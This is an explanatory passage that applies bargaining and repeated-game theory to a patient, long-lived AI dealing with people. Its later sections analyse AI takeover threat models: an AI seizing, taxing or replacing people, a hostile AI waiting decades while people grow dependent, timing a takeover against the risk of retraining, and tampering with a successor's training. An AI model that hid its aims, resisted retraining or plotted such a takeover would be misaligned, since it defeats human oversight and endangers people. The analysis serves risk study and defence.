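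That number is very sensitive to risk. With a 2% yearly chance that the fund fails, or that its later managers abandon its purpose, the expected benefit falls from twenty times to 2.7 times. At 3%, waiting has no advantage. Waiting also does no good if the best opportunity to help comes early, such as a chance to prevent a disaster this decade. A fund can also grow too slowly. Franklin's funds grew by about 1.7% a year in real terms, which would not have kept up with costs that rose by 2%.

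### How patience affects a bargain

Patience can also bring a mind a larger share of each deal. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain. If one side rejects an offer, both have to wait for the next round, and the less patient side loses more by waiting.

Suppose the mind wants to buy the strip of land behind the beach. The sale would create a gain of £1 million for the mind and the landowner to divide, and they exchange one offer a year. Let x be the mind's share when it makes the offer, and y the landowner's share when she does. If she refuses the mind's offer, she can claim y next year, which is worth δ₂y to her today. The mind therefore needs to offer her only that much:

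1 − x = δ₂y.

She can apply the same reasoning to the mind, so 1 − y = δ₁x. Combining the two equations gives the share of whoever proposes first, here the mind:

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the mind's yearly discount factor is 0.99 and the landowner's is 0.9, the mind gets 0.1/0.109, or about 92% of the gain, when it makes the first offer. If she makes the first offer, the mind still gets about 91%. In both cases they agree at once, because each side can work out what it would get by refusing. Two people who both had discount factors of 0.9 would divide the gain 53% to 47%, with the larger share going to whoever made the first offer.

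When the sides exchange offers very quickly, the order stops mattering, and the mind's share approaches

ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂).

With the discount rates used earlier, 0.1% for the mind and 3% for the person, the mind would get 97%. A risk that both sides share makes the split more equal. A 2% chance each year that the sale falls through for good raises the two rates to 2.1% and 5%, and the mind's share falls to 70%.

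A mind that is slow as well as patient may have no advantage. If it took thirty years to answer each offer while the landowner took one year, it would discount the gain by about 3% between refusing an offer and making its own. The landowner would discount by the same amount in her one year, so they would split the gain almost equally. An AI that is both fast and patient would not lose its advantage this way.

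Several things could help the landowner. If another buyer would give her 30% of the gain, the mind has to match that offer. The model assumes that each side knows the other's discount factor, so she might also benefit from hiding how badly she needs the money. In laboratory bargaining games, people often reject small offers they consider unfair, even when refusing costs them money. The model also covers only a single sale, and neighbours who deal with each other repeatedly have other ways to protect themselves.

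Wealth and bargaining power can reinforce each other. A landowner who has to pay a debt by winter will bargain as if she were very impatient, no matter how much she cares about the distant future. A rich mind can wait for a better offer, and each good bargain makes it richer.

### Whether people could copy a patient AI

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world in which people control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, whose aims conflict with theirs, controls 1%. The assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with equal resources can do something similar and gain about as much. If the AI invests in a profitable mine, people with their own capable and trustworthy AI can invest in one too. Ninety-nine such groups should end up with about 99% of the influence. They wouldn't need to know yet what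 they wanted from the future, since they could decide later how to use that influence.

Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail, and the last concerns patience. People care about many things besides the distant future. If they devote only a tenth of their resources to it while the AI devotes all of its own, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. An AI that cared only about the future might also accept hardships or use methods that people would reject. Christiano thinks this may give the AI a one-time advantage, which the majority could partly reverse, for example by taxing savers.

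The AI gains this advantage only once if people invest their tenth as patiently as the AI invests its whole share. If they don't, the Ramsey–Becker result applies. Suppose both earn equal returns, but people spend 3% of their wealth each year and the AI spends 1%. The AI's share of total wealth rises from 1% to about 7% after a century, 36% after two centuries, and half after about 230 years. A small difference in yearly spending could therefore matter more than the initial difference in how much each side sets aside.

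Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, called Christiano's treatment of this problem "too glib". People might conclude, after enough reflection, that they should have cared much more about the long term. Even a one-time advantage for the AI could then deprive them of much of the future's potential value, and Dai wasn't sure the advantage would occur only once. He also doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and if their own AI deferred to their mistaken short-term wishes, it would repeat their mistakes.

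Christiano answered that he also worried about people not understanding or caring about the long-term future. Someone might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which would be worse than not competing at all. He said the AI he had in mind could act on a general wish, such as gaining resources while leaving its user in control of them, rather than follow every passing instruction. People with an AI that reliably did this could benefit from plans they couldn't have devised themselves.

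Christiano claims only that the assumption is a good enough approximation to work with, not that it is strictly true. Of the 23 readers who recorded a probability on the forum that it is good enough, half put it at 28% or lower, and the answers ranged from 5% to 75%. These were volunteers judging an informal claim, so their answers are better evidence of disagreement than of whether the claim is true.

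He also notes that a majority can stop a minority's strategy instead of copying it. Parliament banned later wills like Thellusson's within three years of his death, long before his own fortune could have grown to £14 million. It could act so early because the will was public. An AI that saved through many separate companies might give much less warning.

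## Cooperation between a long-lived mind and short-lived people

Rubinstein's bargaining model predicts how two sides will divide a gain, but not whether they will keep the bargain. Suppose the mind has agreed to maintain the coastal city's sea wall, and the city has agreed to keep the land behind the beach free of houses. The mind could save money by skipping repairs, and the city could raise money by selling plots to developers. Perhaps no court can force a city that makes its own laws, or an AI with property in twenty countries, to honour the deal. In that case, each side will keep its word only if it would lose more if the relationship ended than it would gain by cheating.

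Economists analyse this as a repeated game, a situation that the same players or their successors face repeatedly. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both sides choose at the same time whether to cooperate or cheat. They get 3 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each side gets more by cheating, whatever the other does.

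### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats, and always cheats from then on. Game theorists call this strategy "grim trigger". If both sides keep cooperating, each gets 3 units a round forever, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A side that cheats gets 5 units now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

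3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. If cheating yielded 4 units instead of 5, a δ of one third would be enough. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, a 2026 paper, uses the same kind of calculation to find how likely it must be that each round of a test is followed by another.

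A side that always cheats can guarantee itself 1 unit a round, so no threat is harsher than permanent mutual cheating. If that threat can't sustain full cooperation, a milder one can't either. Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them, a result economists call a folk theorem. But mutual cheating is also stable at any level of patience, because neither side gains by being the only one to cooperate.

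The calculation assumes that neither side knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would cheat in that round, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before would then bring no later benefit, so they would cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People know they will die but seldom know when, so a yearly hazard rate describes their position better than a fixed end date.

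### How slowness can undo patience

The discount factor covers one round, so it falls as the decision interval grows. The table uses the same discount rates as before, 3% a year for a person and 0.1% for the mind.

| Years between moves | Person's δ | Mind's δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| 23 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 693 | Almost 0 | 0.50 |

If moves come every ten years, both sides can cooperate. If they are more than about 23 years apart, the person gains by cheating, because the punishment comes too late to deter them. The mind can foresee this, so it has no reason to cooperate either. Its patience doesn't help, since the person is the one who is tempted. If the person also thinks there is a 2% chance each year that the relationship will end for some other reason, the limit falls to 14 years.

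A patient but slow mind could therefore be a worse partner than an impatient one that answers within a year. It might avoid this problem by hiring a faster deputy with the power to respond on its behalf. It could also ask the person for a deposit. With fifty years between moves, cheating gains the person about 1.4 units in present value, so a deposit worth more than that would remove the temptation, provided someone trustworthy could seize it as soon as the person cheated.

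A fast mind can have the opposite problem. The kilo-em that discounts at 3% per felt year would gain by cheating unless the city could punish it within about eight days, which a council that meets quarterly could not do. A fast AI that discounts at 0.1% per calendar year would not have this reason to cheat.

### Cheating that takes years to discover

Slow detection does the same damage as slow moves. Suppose both sides move every year, but nobody notices cheating until it has gone on for k years. The cheat collects 5 units in each of those years, and the condition for cooperation becomes

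δ^k ≥ 0.5.

For a person who discounts at 3%, k can be at most 23. A city that secretly let builders weaken the ground under the wall might escape discovery for longer than that.

Cooperation is a little easier to sustain when cheating is detected by chance, because detection may come early. If cheating has a constant probability q of being discovered each year, cooperation pays when q is at least (1 − δ)/δ, or about 3% a year for this person. If only a great storm would expose the damage, one every twenty years on average is enough, but with one every fifty years the city and the mind would also need inspections. For a mind that discounts at 0.1%, a 0.1% yearly chance of exposure is enough.

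Mistaken accusations can also end agreements. With grim trigger and a 2% chance of a false alarm each year, half of all agreements would collapse within 35 years even if nobody ever cheated. The two sides could instead cheat for a fixed time after an offence and then resume cooperating. If they move and detect cheating yearly, two years of this is enough to deter the person, who would gain 2 units once by cheating and then lose 2 in each of the next two years. For more complicated cases, Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, give a general method for working out what very patient players can achieve when others don't observe their actions directly.

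### One lasting partner and many brief ones

So far both sides have stayed in the game indefinitely. At the other extreme, the mind deals with a new person in every round. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) studies games of this kind. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each short-run player cheats because no later round can reward or punish them, so the long-run player cheats too, no matter how patient it is.

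Changing the order of moves can restore cooperation. If the person moves first and the mind responds within the same round, the person has a reason to cooperate because the mind will punish cheating. The mind has a reason to cooperate in return because later people will cheat if they learn that it betrayed someone. With the payoffs used here, the mind still needs a δ of at least 0.5, but the people need no patience. A mind that discounts at 0.1% would meet this requirement if a new partner came along only once every fifty years. If the mind moves first, though, the person will cheat in reply, and cooperation fails again.

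This would suggest that people should deliver their side of a bargain first, even though that seems riskier. Going first is safe only if the mind values its later dealings and the people it deals with later know how it behaved. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that every player has seen all the previous play. A mind that could erase or forge the record of a betrayal would lose its reason to be honest.

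Sometimes people also need to see how the mind made its choice. Suppose the mind promises to inspect a random tenth of building sites, but inspections cost money. If people see only which sites it inspected, they can't tell whether a year with few inspections was due to chance or a broken promise. To keep the mind honest, they would have to treat it worse after such years, even when it had followed the rule. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this can lower the best result the long-run player can get, and that the loss doesn't disappear as the player becomes more patient. If people could check the mind's random draws afterwards, they wouldn't have to punish it when chance selected few sites.

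### Reputation

A patient mind may do better if people are unsure what kind of mind it is. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-run player that faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but has seen everything that happened before. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-run player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit itself to. If the long-run player is patient enough, it can then expect to do almost as well as if it had made that commitment.

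*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a textbook game that shows how this works. Suppose the mind sells building materials of high or low quality, and each buyer places either a custom order or a standard one.

| | Custom order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | Mind 2, buyer 3 | Mind 0, buyer 2 |
| Low quality | Mind 3, buyer 0 | Mind 1, buyer 1 |

In a single sale, low quality always earns the mind one unit more than high quality. Buyers know this and place standard orders, so the mind earns one unit. A buyer would place a custom order only if they thought the chance of high quality was at least 50%.

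Now suppose buyers think there is a 1% chance that the mind is of a kind that always supplies high quality. Each time it supplies high quality to a buyer who thought this less than 50% likely, the next buyer's estimate of that chance should at least double. After six such sales the estimate is above 64%, and later buyers will place custom orders as long as the mind keeps up its quality. The mind can therefore guarantee itself an average of at least 2δ⁶ units per sale. With one sale a year and a discount rate of 0.1%, that is 1.99 units. With one sale every 25 years, it falls to 1.72. If the mind discounted at 3% and sold once every 25 years, it would be only 0.02.

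Reputation doesn't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where both sides move at once, because the best response to a reliable cooperator, for someone who plays only once, is still to cheat. Reputation also helps less when people move first, because if nobody trusts the mind, it never gets to show that it would have repaid their trust. Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs adjusting for cases where different strategies look the same to an observer.

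The theorem also favours the mind rather than the people. Manea contrasts it with the earlier result in *Reputation*, a set of MIT lecture slides. When everyone is certain of the long-run player's aims, many outcomes are possible, including some that are poor for that player. A little doubt about those aims can rule out the poor outcomes. In the sale of building materials, the buyers also benefit. But if the mind most wants people to believe that it never makes concessions, patience could help it build that reputation too.

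### Institutions with overlapping members

People can avoid being a series of strangers to a long-lived mind by forming an institution whose members don't all leave at once. The economist Jacques Crémer showed in 1986 how an organisation can sustain cooperation even though every member eventually retires.

Suppose a council has four members who serve four terms each, and one of them retires every term. In each term, a member who works uses up 2 units and produces 1 unit for each of the four members. Working therefore leaves a member 1 unit worse off, but if everybody works, each gains 2. Members in their last term stop working because their colleagues can't punish them afterward. The other three keep working because, if they do, they will be able to stop in their own last term. A new member who works for three terms gets 1 unit in each and 3 in the last term, for a total of 6. One who refuses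 to work gets 2 units in the first term and nothing later, if the others then stop working for good. Even with five-year terms and a discount rate of 3%, all three prefer to work.

With staggered terms, an outsider would always see three of the council's four members working. If all four retired on the same day, they would all stop working in the last term, and cooperation in the earlier terms would unravel, as it does in any game with a known end. To keep its promises, a city therefore needs staggered terms more than long careers.

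*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) generalised the result, showing that members can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough. When their births are far enough apart, the others can punish a cheat until that member dies, and then reward themselves for having carried out the punishment. An institution like this can act as a single lasting partner to a long-lived mind, even though its members die and are replaced.

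Members still need to know what their colleagues did. *Overlapping Generation Games with Mixed Strategies* proves a similar theorem for cases in which members see one another's choices but not the random draws behind them. Learning about the past only from one's predecessors is riskier. *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) shows that generations who care about their successors but hear about the past through private messages can get stuck in outcomes even worse than those each could have guaranteed itself in a single round. A public archive would therefore help the city more than accounts passed privately from each mayor to the next.

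Zhu and colleagues analyse a larger population in which no two agents ever meet twice. In each meeting, one agent can give the other a benefit b at a loss of c to itself. If only those two see what happened, self-interested agents never give. If everyone can see it, or the recipient tells everyone truthfully, agents can sustain giving whenever their discount factor is at least c/b. Truthful gossip can therefore replace full records, though everyone may still ignore it and give nothing.

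### Trading early gains for later ones

A difference in patience can also give the two sides something to trade. Suppose the mind and the city jointly own land that brings in £1 million a year. If they split the income equally each year, each gets half of what the land is worth to it. They could instead agree that the city takes all the income for the first fifty years and the mind takes all of it after that. The city, discounting at 3% a year, would then get 78% of what the land is worth to it, and the mind, discounting at 0.1%, would get 95%.

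Both sides gain if the handover is between 23 and 693 years away. The economists Ehud Lehrer and Ady Pauzner showed in 1999 that two players with different discount factors can both get more from such a trade than from any constant division. They also showed that some of these trades can't last, however patient the players are.

In this example, the city has received all its benefits by year 50, and its residents must then hand over £1 million a year under an agreement their grandparents made. They lose nothing by breaking it. If breaking it would get them a quarter of the income, the agreement has to leave them at least a quarter for them to keep it. Measured at each party's own discount rate, the city's share of the land's value then rises to 83% and the mind's falls to 71%. Both still do better than with an equal split, but the mind gets less than it would if the city could be relied on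 to keep the original agreement.

The mind might accept a substantial risk of default. If the city could default only once, at the handover, the mind would prefer the original trade to an equal split as long as it thought the city was more than 53% likely to pay. It could also ask for the payments to begin earlier and grow slowly, so that the city never faced one sudden loss. This would reduce the gain from trade, because the city would get less in the years it cares about most.

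### Promises that bind successors

Governments have trouble making long-term promises even when they mean to keep them. In British constitutional law, no parliament can bind a later one, so each can repeal its predecessors' laws. This limits the control that the dead have over the living, much as limits on trusts do, but it also means that a law passed in 2026 can't guarantee a payment in 2076.

Governments keep many old promises because breaking them would be expensive. In 2015 the British government paid off the last of its undated bonds, some of which had refinanced debts from the eighteenth century. Parliament could have cancelled those debts at any time, but lenders would then have charged more for new loans.

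A well-known long promise between states is the lease of Hong Kong's New Territories. In 1898 China leased the territory, which made up most of the colony, to Britain for 99 years. The Qing dynasty that signed the lease fell in 1912. The Communist government that took power in 1949 rejected such treaties as the product of foreign pressure, but it left the British in place. Apart from the Japanese occupation during the Second World War, the lease ran its full term, and Britain returned the land on 1 July 1997.

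Both sides had reasons to wait for the 99-year lease to end that had little to do with the agreement they signed in 1898. China earned much of its foreign currency through the colony, and Britain could not have defended it. When the lease ended, Britain also returned Hong Kong Island and southern Kowloon, which China had ceded permanently, because they could hardly function without the leased land.

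The fixed end date of Britain's lease on the New Territories caused trouble well before it arrived in 1997. As the date approached, nobody could grant a long lease on land there, and in 1979 Hong Kong's governor raised the problem in Beijing. A long-lived mind that agreed on a single final date with a city could expect similar worries decades before that date.

Hong Kong is also an unrepresentative example, because the other two 99-year leases that China granted at about the same time ended early. Japan seized Germany's, at Jiaozhou Bay, in 1914, and France gave up Guangzhouwan after the Second World War. Hong Kong's lease ran its full term because successive governments on both sides preferred it to the alternatives. A mind that wanted a promise to last a century would do better to make each generation gain from keeping it than to rely on its wording.

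### Experiments with language models

Researchers can't run an experiment with rounds fifty years apart, but they have tested whether AI systems cooperate more when they expect the game to continue. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used the same payoffs as above and put language models into tournaments with ten fixed strategies, including grim trigger. They told the models the chance that a match would end after each round. With chances of 10%, 25% and 75%, a player that valued later points as much as earlier ones would have a δ of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25 respectively, so cooperation should fail only in the last case.

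Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved roughly as the theory predicts. It cooperated in 85% of its moves when the match was least likely to end, 77% at the middle probability and 2% at the highest. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88%, 87% and 96% of its moves at the same three probabilities. After each phase of a tournament, strategies that scored well gained copies and the others lost them. In the tournament with the shortest matches, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, and Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old, so the difference between the two companies' models may not hold for later systems.

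Zhu and colleagues varied the discount factor directly. Nine copies of a model played the giving game, in which a donor gave up 1 for a recipient to gain 5, so giving could leave the donor better off overall at any discount factor of at least 0.2. Recipients could tell the whole group what a donor had done. The table shows how often donors gave.

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
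| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Models that reason before they answer mostly followed the incentives, while GPT-4o mini gave almost every time, whatever the discount factor. When the game had a known last round, DeepSeek's reasoning mode stopped giving, but GPT-4o mini still gave 96% of the time. Without gossip, all four reasoning models gave nothing, even at a discount factor of 0.99. These results show that some models can act on a discount factor they are given, but not how much weight the models would give the future if no one specified it.

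Other experiments found a weaker link between cooperation and the chance of future rounds, or no link. In *CoopEval* (2026), changing the chance of another round made no clear difference to cooperation between repeat partners. When models instead saw a new partner's record, they cooperated slightly more if the game was less likely to continue, which is the opposite of what theory predicts. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) tested a trust game with continuation chances from 70% to 95%. Most models' earnings peaked at about 92.5%, where cooperation was also near its peak. Beyond that point, longer games helped some models and hurt others.

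The information researchers give a model can matter as much as the game itself. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, from 2026, reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through fifteen rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Nobody had told the models when the game would end, so their cooperation may have been sensible. If they had known that the fifteenth round was the last, theory would have predicted cheating in every round.

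*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models stayed highly cooperative in both conditions. Qwen cooperated in every round, but Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%). If a model cooperates with everyone, we can learn little from its behaviour about whether it would keep a promise for the sake of future dealings.

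Planning further ahead lets an agent see more of the future that cheating would spoil, but whether it then cooperates more depends on its partner, as Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) found in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*. Their agents were programs, simpler than language models, that predicted what a partner would do and chose moves accordingly. Each agent gave its partner's payoff a set weight on a scale from 0 to 1. When both agents used a weight of 0.4 and the partner looked one move ahead, both sides cooperated in 52.9% of rounds if the agent also looked one move ahead, but in only 46.1% if it looked three moves ahead. At weights of 0.5 or more, the agent's planning depth made almost no difference.

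The effect reversed against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other side's last move. With a weight of 0.3, the agent cooperated 47.0% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 94.7% when it looked two ahead, and its average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. Looking further ahead helped because the agent could predict that cooperating now would bring cooperation in the next round. Against partners whose later moves hardly depended on its own, it mainly predicted that cheating would bring a higher payoff. A city that wanted a far-sighted mind to keep its promises would therefore have to respond predictably to the mind's conduct.

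## When the patient mind is stronger or expects to become so

The threat to stop cooperating restrains a long-lived mind only if the mind would lose something when cooperation ended. A mind strong enough to take the land behind the beach might not need an agreement with the city. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what could restrain an AI that strong if it gave no weight to human welfare. He draws on economists' studies of bandits and autocrats, who also live off people too weak to resist them.

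In Thompson's example, an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, starting with the one in which people have the most power over the AI.

### From sanctions to payment in advance

At first, people can still punish theft, for instance by limiting the AI's electricity or computing power. They will do so only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 5 units by tolerating a theft and 3 by punishing it, the threat is believable and the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 8 by punishing it, the AI steals. Even a law-abiding AI could therefore get away with thefts too small to be worth punishing.

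Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that rival AIs of equal strength control other places and people can move some of their production there. An AI that took everything would drive people away, so it may limit what it takes each year so that they stay. This helps people only if a rival would treat them better, and the rivals might collude.

In the third case, a single AI rules and nobody can leave. Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a bandit who expects to rule the same people for years does better by taxing them than by robbing them of everything. People who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more.

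Let S be what the AI gets in the year it seizes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T its yearly income if it taxes people instead. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, δ must be at least 6/9, or about 0.67. This condition has the same form as the threshold for cooperation in a repeated game, and a local AI can also use it to decide whether to risk driving people to its rivals. An AI doesn't need much patience to meet the condition. If a period is a year, any AI with a discount rate below about 40% a year would tax.

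The condition is harder to meet if people keep producing after a seizure. If s is 3 instead of 1, δ must be at least 0.86. An AI that could take everything and then force people to hand over 4 units or more every year would never choose to tax. People are protected here because they produce less when they have nothing to gain, and coercion can weaken that protection.

Thompson accepts that the same reasoning applies to slavery. A patient owner would feed, treat and educate slaves as far as that raised their output. People would survive under such an AI, but the model gives no reason to expect them to be free.

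In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future taxes to protect. Thompson adapts a study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay first and wait for people to make the goods. Suppose the zinc is worth 5 units to the AI on delivery, and the AI could get 4 by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if its discount factor over the wait is at least 4/5. People deliver because otherwise the AI would take what little they have.

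Thompson calls this his bleakest case, but by his own payoffs people do better here than under the AI that taxes them, because they get paid. He lets them withhold their output here but gives them no choices in the previous case. How well people do under a dominant AI therefore depends heavily on whether they could still refuse to work.

### Three doubtful premises

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it could back itself up, so it would have no natural lifespan and most of its existence would lie in the future. But a long life doesn't make a mind patient, and losses even a few weeks away might not deter a fast AI that discounted them by how long the wait felt.

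A backup doesn't guarantee that the AI will stay in charge, either. Suppose it cares only about income it collects itself, and discounts future income only because it might lose power. With the numbers above, it would seize everything if it thought it had less than a two-thirds chance of still being in power a year later.

Thompson also assumes that human output stays valuable. He argues that even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, it would leave that work to people because its computing power might be worth more in designing new machines. Economists call this comparative advantage. It explains why the AI might trade with people who already exist, but it doesn't guarantee that what they produce is worth more than the land and energy they use. Horses could still do useful work after tractors arrived, yet their number in the United States fell from more than 20 million around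 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

The third premise is that the payoffs stay fixed. A very patient AI has the most to gain from changing them.

### When replacing people pays

The following extension is this reference's own, not Thompson's. Suppose the AI can build machines to do people's work. This costs K once, and from the next year on the machines yield R a year. The AI keeps taxing people during the year in which it pays for the machines. Replacing people is then worth T − K + δR/(1 − δ), while taxing them forever is worth T + δT/(1 − δ). Replacement pays when

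K ≤ δ(R − T)/(1 − δ).

If R is 6 and K is 100, δ must be at least 100/102, or about 0.98. For yearly periods, that means a discount rate below about 2%. The table shows what each course of action is worth to the AI, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly discount rate | Seize everything | Tax forever | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5 | 10.2 | −87 |
| 3% | 43 | 135 | 101 |
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 4,002 | 5,901 |

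Great patience can reverse Thompson's result, because the AI bears the loss from replacing people only once but benefits forever. The AI that discounts at 0.1% therefore replaces people, while the one that discounts at 3% taxes them.

This happens only if R is larger than T. If people always gave the AI more than machines could, no amount of patience would make replacing them worthwhile. If better technology cut the cost, K, to 65, the AI that discounts at 3% would also replace people. Danger to the AI makes replacement less attractive. With a 2% chance each year of losing everything, even the most patient AI in the table would keep taxing people instead of replacing them.

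An AI could replace people without killing them, but once it no longer needed their work, it would have no selfish reason to leave them land or electricity it could use. Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't need people and harms them only as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests that people might pay it to stop. They could pay only if they still had something it wanted.

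### Waiting while people grow dependent

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy describes how an AI could become that strong without open conflict. A hostile AI would begin by being useful, spreading through power grids, telecommunications, finance, health care and supply chains. People would hand over more and more decisions to it because that was convenient and efficient. Over decades, it could also influence policy and the use of resources. By the time it acted openly, people would depend on it too much to resist. Yampolskiy still thinks a sudden takeover is possible but argues that discussion of AI risk has neglected the slow kind.

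Thompson's first case helps explain why dependence matters. Suppose the coastal city would lose 3 units by switching off a misbehaving AI and 5 by tolerating the misbehaviour. Twenty years later the AI runs the hospitals and the flood pumps, and the city would lose 30 by switching it off. The city can still do so, but its threat is no longer believable.

This kind of dependence can develop without anyone planning it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The computers' owners had come to depend on CrowdStrike by choosing a popular product.

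Yampolskiy's reason for expecting patience is weaker. He notes that biologists and economists often treat the ability to delay rewards as a sign of intelligence. That may be true of animals and people, but it is little evidence of how much weight a machine would give to distant outcomes.

A hostile AI that was waiting would behave like a loyal one, so decades of good service would be poor evidence of its aims. People could still measure how much they depended on it. If a hospital runs without its AI for one day a month, its managers know how much switching it off would disrupt. A city with two independent AI suppliers could also drop one more easily.

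### Can the AI afford to wait?

Waiting is risky for the AI as well. Its developers may retrain it and change its aims, replace it with a newer model or abandon the project, and a rival AI may overtake it. Suppose an AI would have a 1% chance of taking over today, this chance rises by one percentage point a year, and the AI faces a constant hazard rate of losing its opportunity for good. As with the cake that improves every year, it should wait while the percentage growth rate of its chance of success exceeds the hazard rate.

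| Hazard rate | Best time to act | Chance of success then | Chance of lasting until then and succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | After 1 year | 2% | 1.2% |
| 10% a year | After 9 years | 10% | 4.1% |
| 5% a year | After 19 years | 20% | 7.7% |
| 2% a year | After 49 years | 50% | 19% |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show that waiting decades makes sense only if the hazard rate is no more than a few per cent. AI models today don't stay in use for nearly that long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, but a model in storage can't carry out a plan.

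An AI that faced a high hazard rate might make an early takeover attempt that people could defeat and learn from. It could also misjudge the risk and wait too long. Or it might try to get what it wanted by persuasion or trade, which are less dangerous for it than a failed takeover.

Replacement matters less to an AI if its successors share its aims, because they can continue its plan. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which is about AIs that hide their real aims from their developers, gives reasons to doubt that successors would share them. Two hostile AIs could easily want different things, especially if each cared mainly about itself. An AI could try to pass on its aims by interfering with its successor's training, but it would have to do so secretly, and its developers had failed to instil the aims they wanted even when working openly. *Let’s compensate misaligned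 AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes that developers vary their training methods so that successive generations start with different goals. That would give an AI less reason to wait, though it might also encourage earlier takeover attempts.

The hazard would fall sharply if an AI controlled its own computers and could prevent retraining. Yampolskiy's scenario is therefore more plausible after an AI has escaped much of its developers' control.

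### Why people might not believe a growing power

An AI that expected to grow stronger could promise to treat people well later in return for peace now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why such promises are hard to believe. In its model, two sides divide an income every year, and either can fight to get all of it. Fighting destroys part of the income, so some peaceful division would always leave both better off. But nobody enforces agreements, and the rising side will never accept less in the future than it could get by fighting then, which limits what it can credibly promise now. If the declining side can get more by fighting now than the rising side can credibly promise, it will fight.

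Suppose the income is 1 unit a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The AI would have a 10% chance of winning a war this year and a 50% chance from next year on. If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 units a year. If they wait, they get at most the whole unit this year. From next year the AI can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 units a year by fighting, so people can keep no more than 0.6. Fighting now is better for them if

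0.72 > (1 − δ) + 0.6δ,

which is true when δ is above 0.7. People who discount at 3% a year would therefore attack. Patience, which helps to sustain cooperation in a repeated game, makes war more likely here because patient people care more about the years in which they will be weak.

If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 30%, people could keep 0.76 units a year and would have no reason to attack. When both sides are very patient, people have a reason to attack only if the AI's chance of winning rises by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the income that war destroys. That is 25 percentage points in this example. The speed of the change matters too. If the AI's chance of winning rose from 10% to 50% in steps of five points a year, no single step would be large enough to meet Powell's condition for war.

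Slow growth makes a peaceful bargain easier to reach, but it also suits Yampolskiy's hostile AI. People who could keep as much as 0.92 units a year at the start might end up with 0.6, without ever reaching a year in which they would have done better by fighting.

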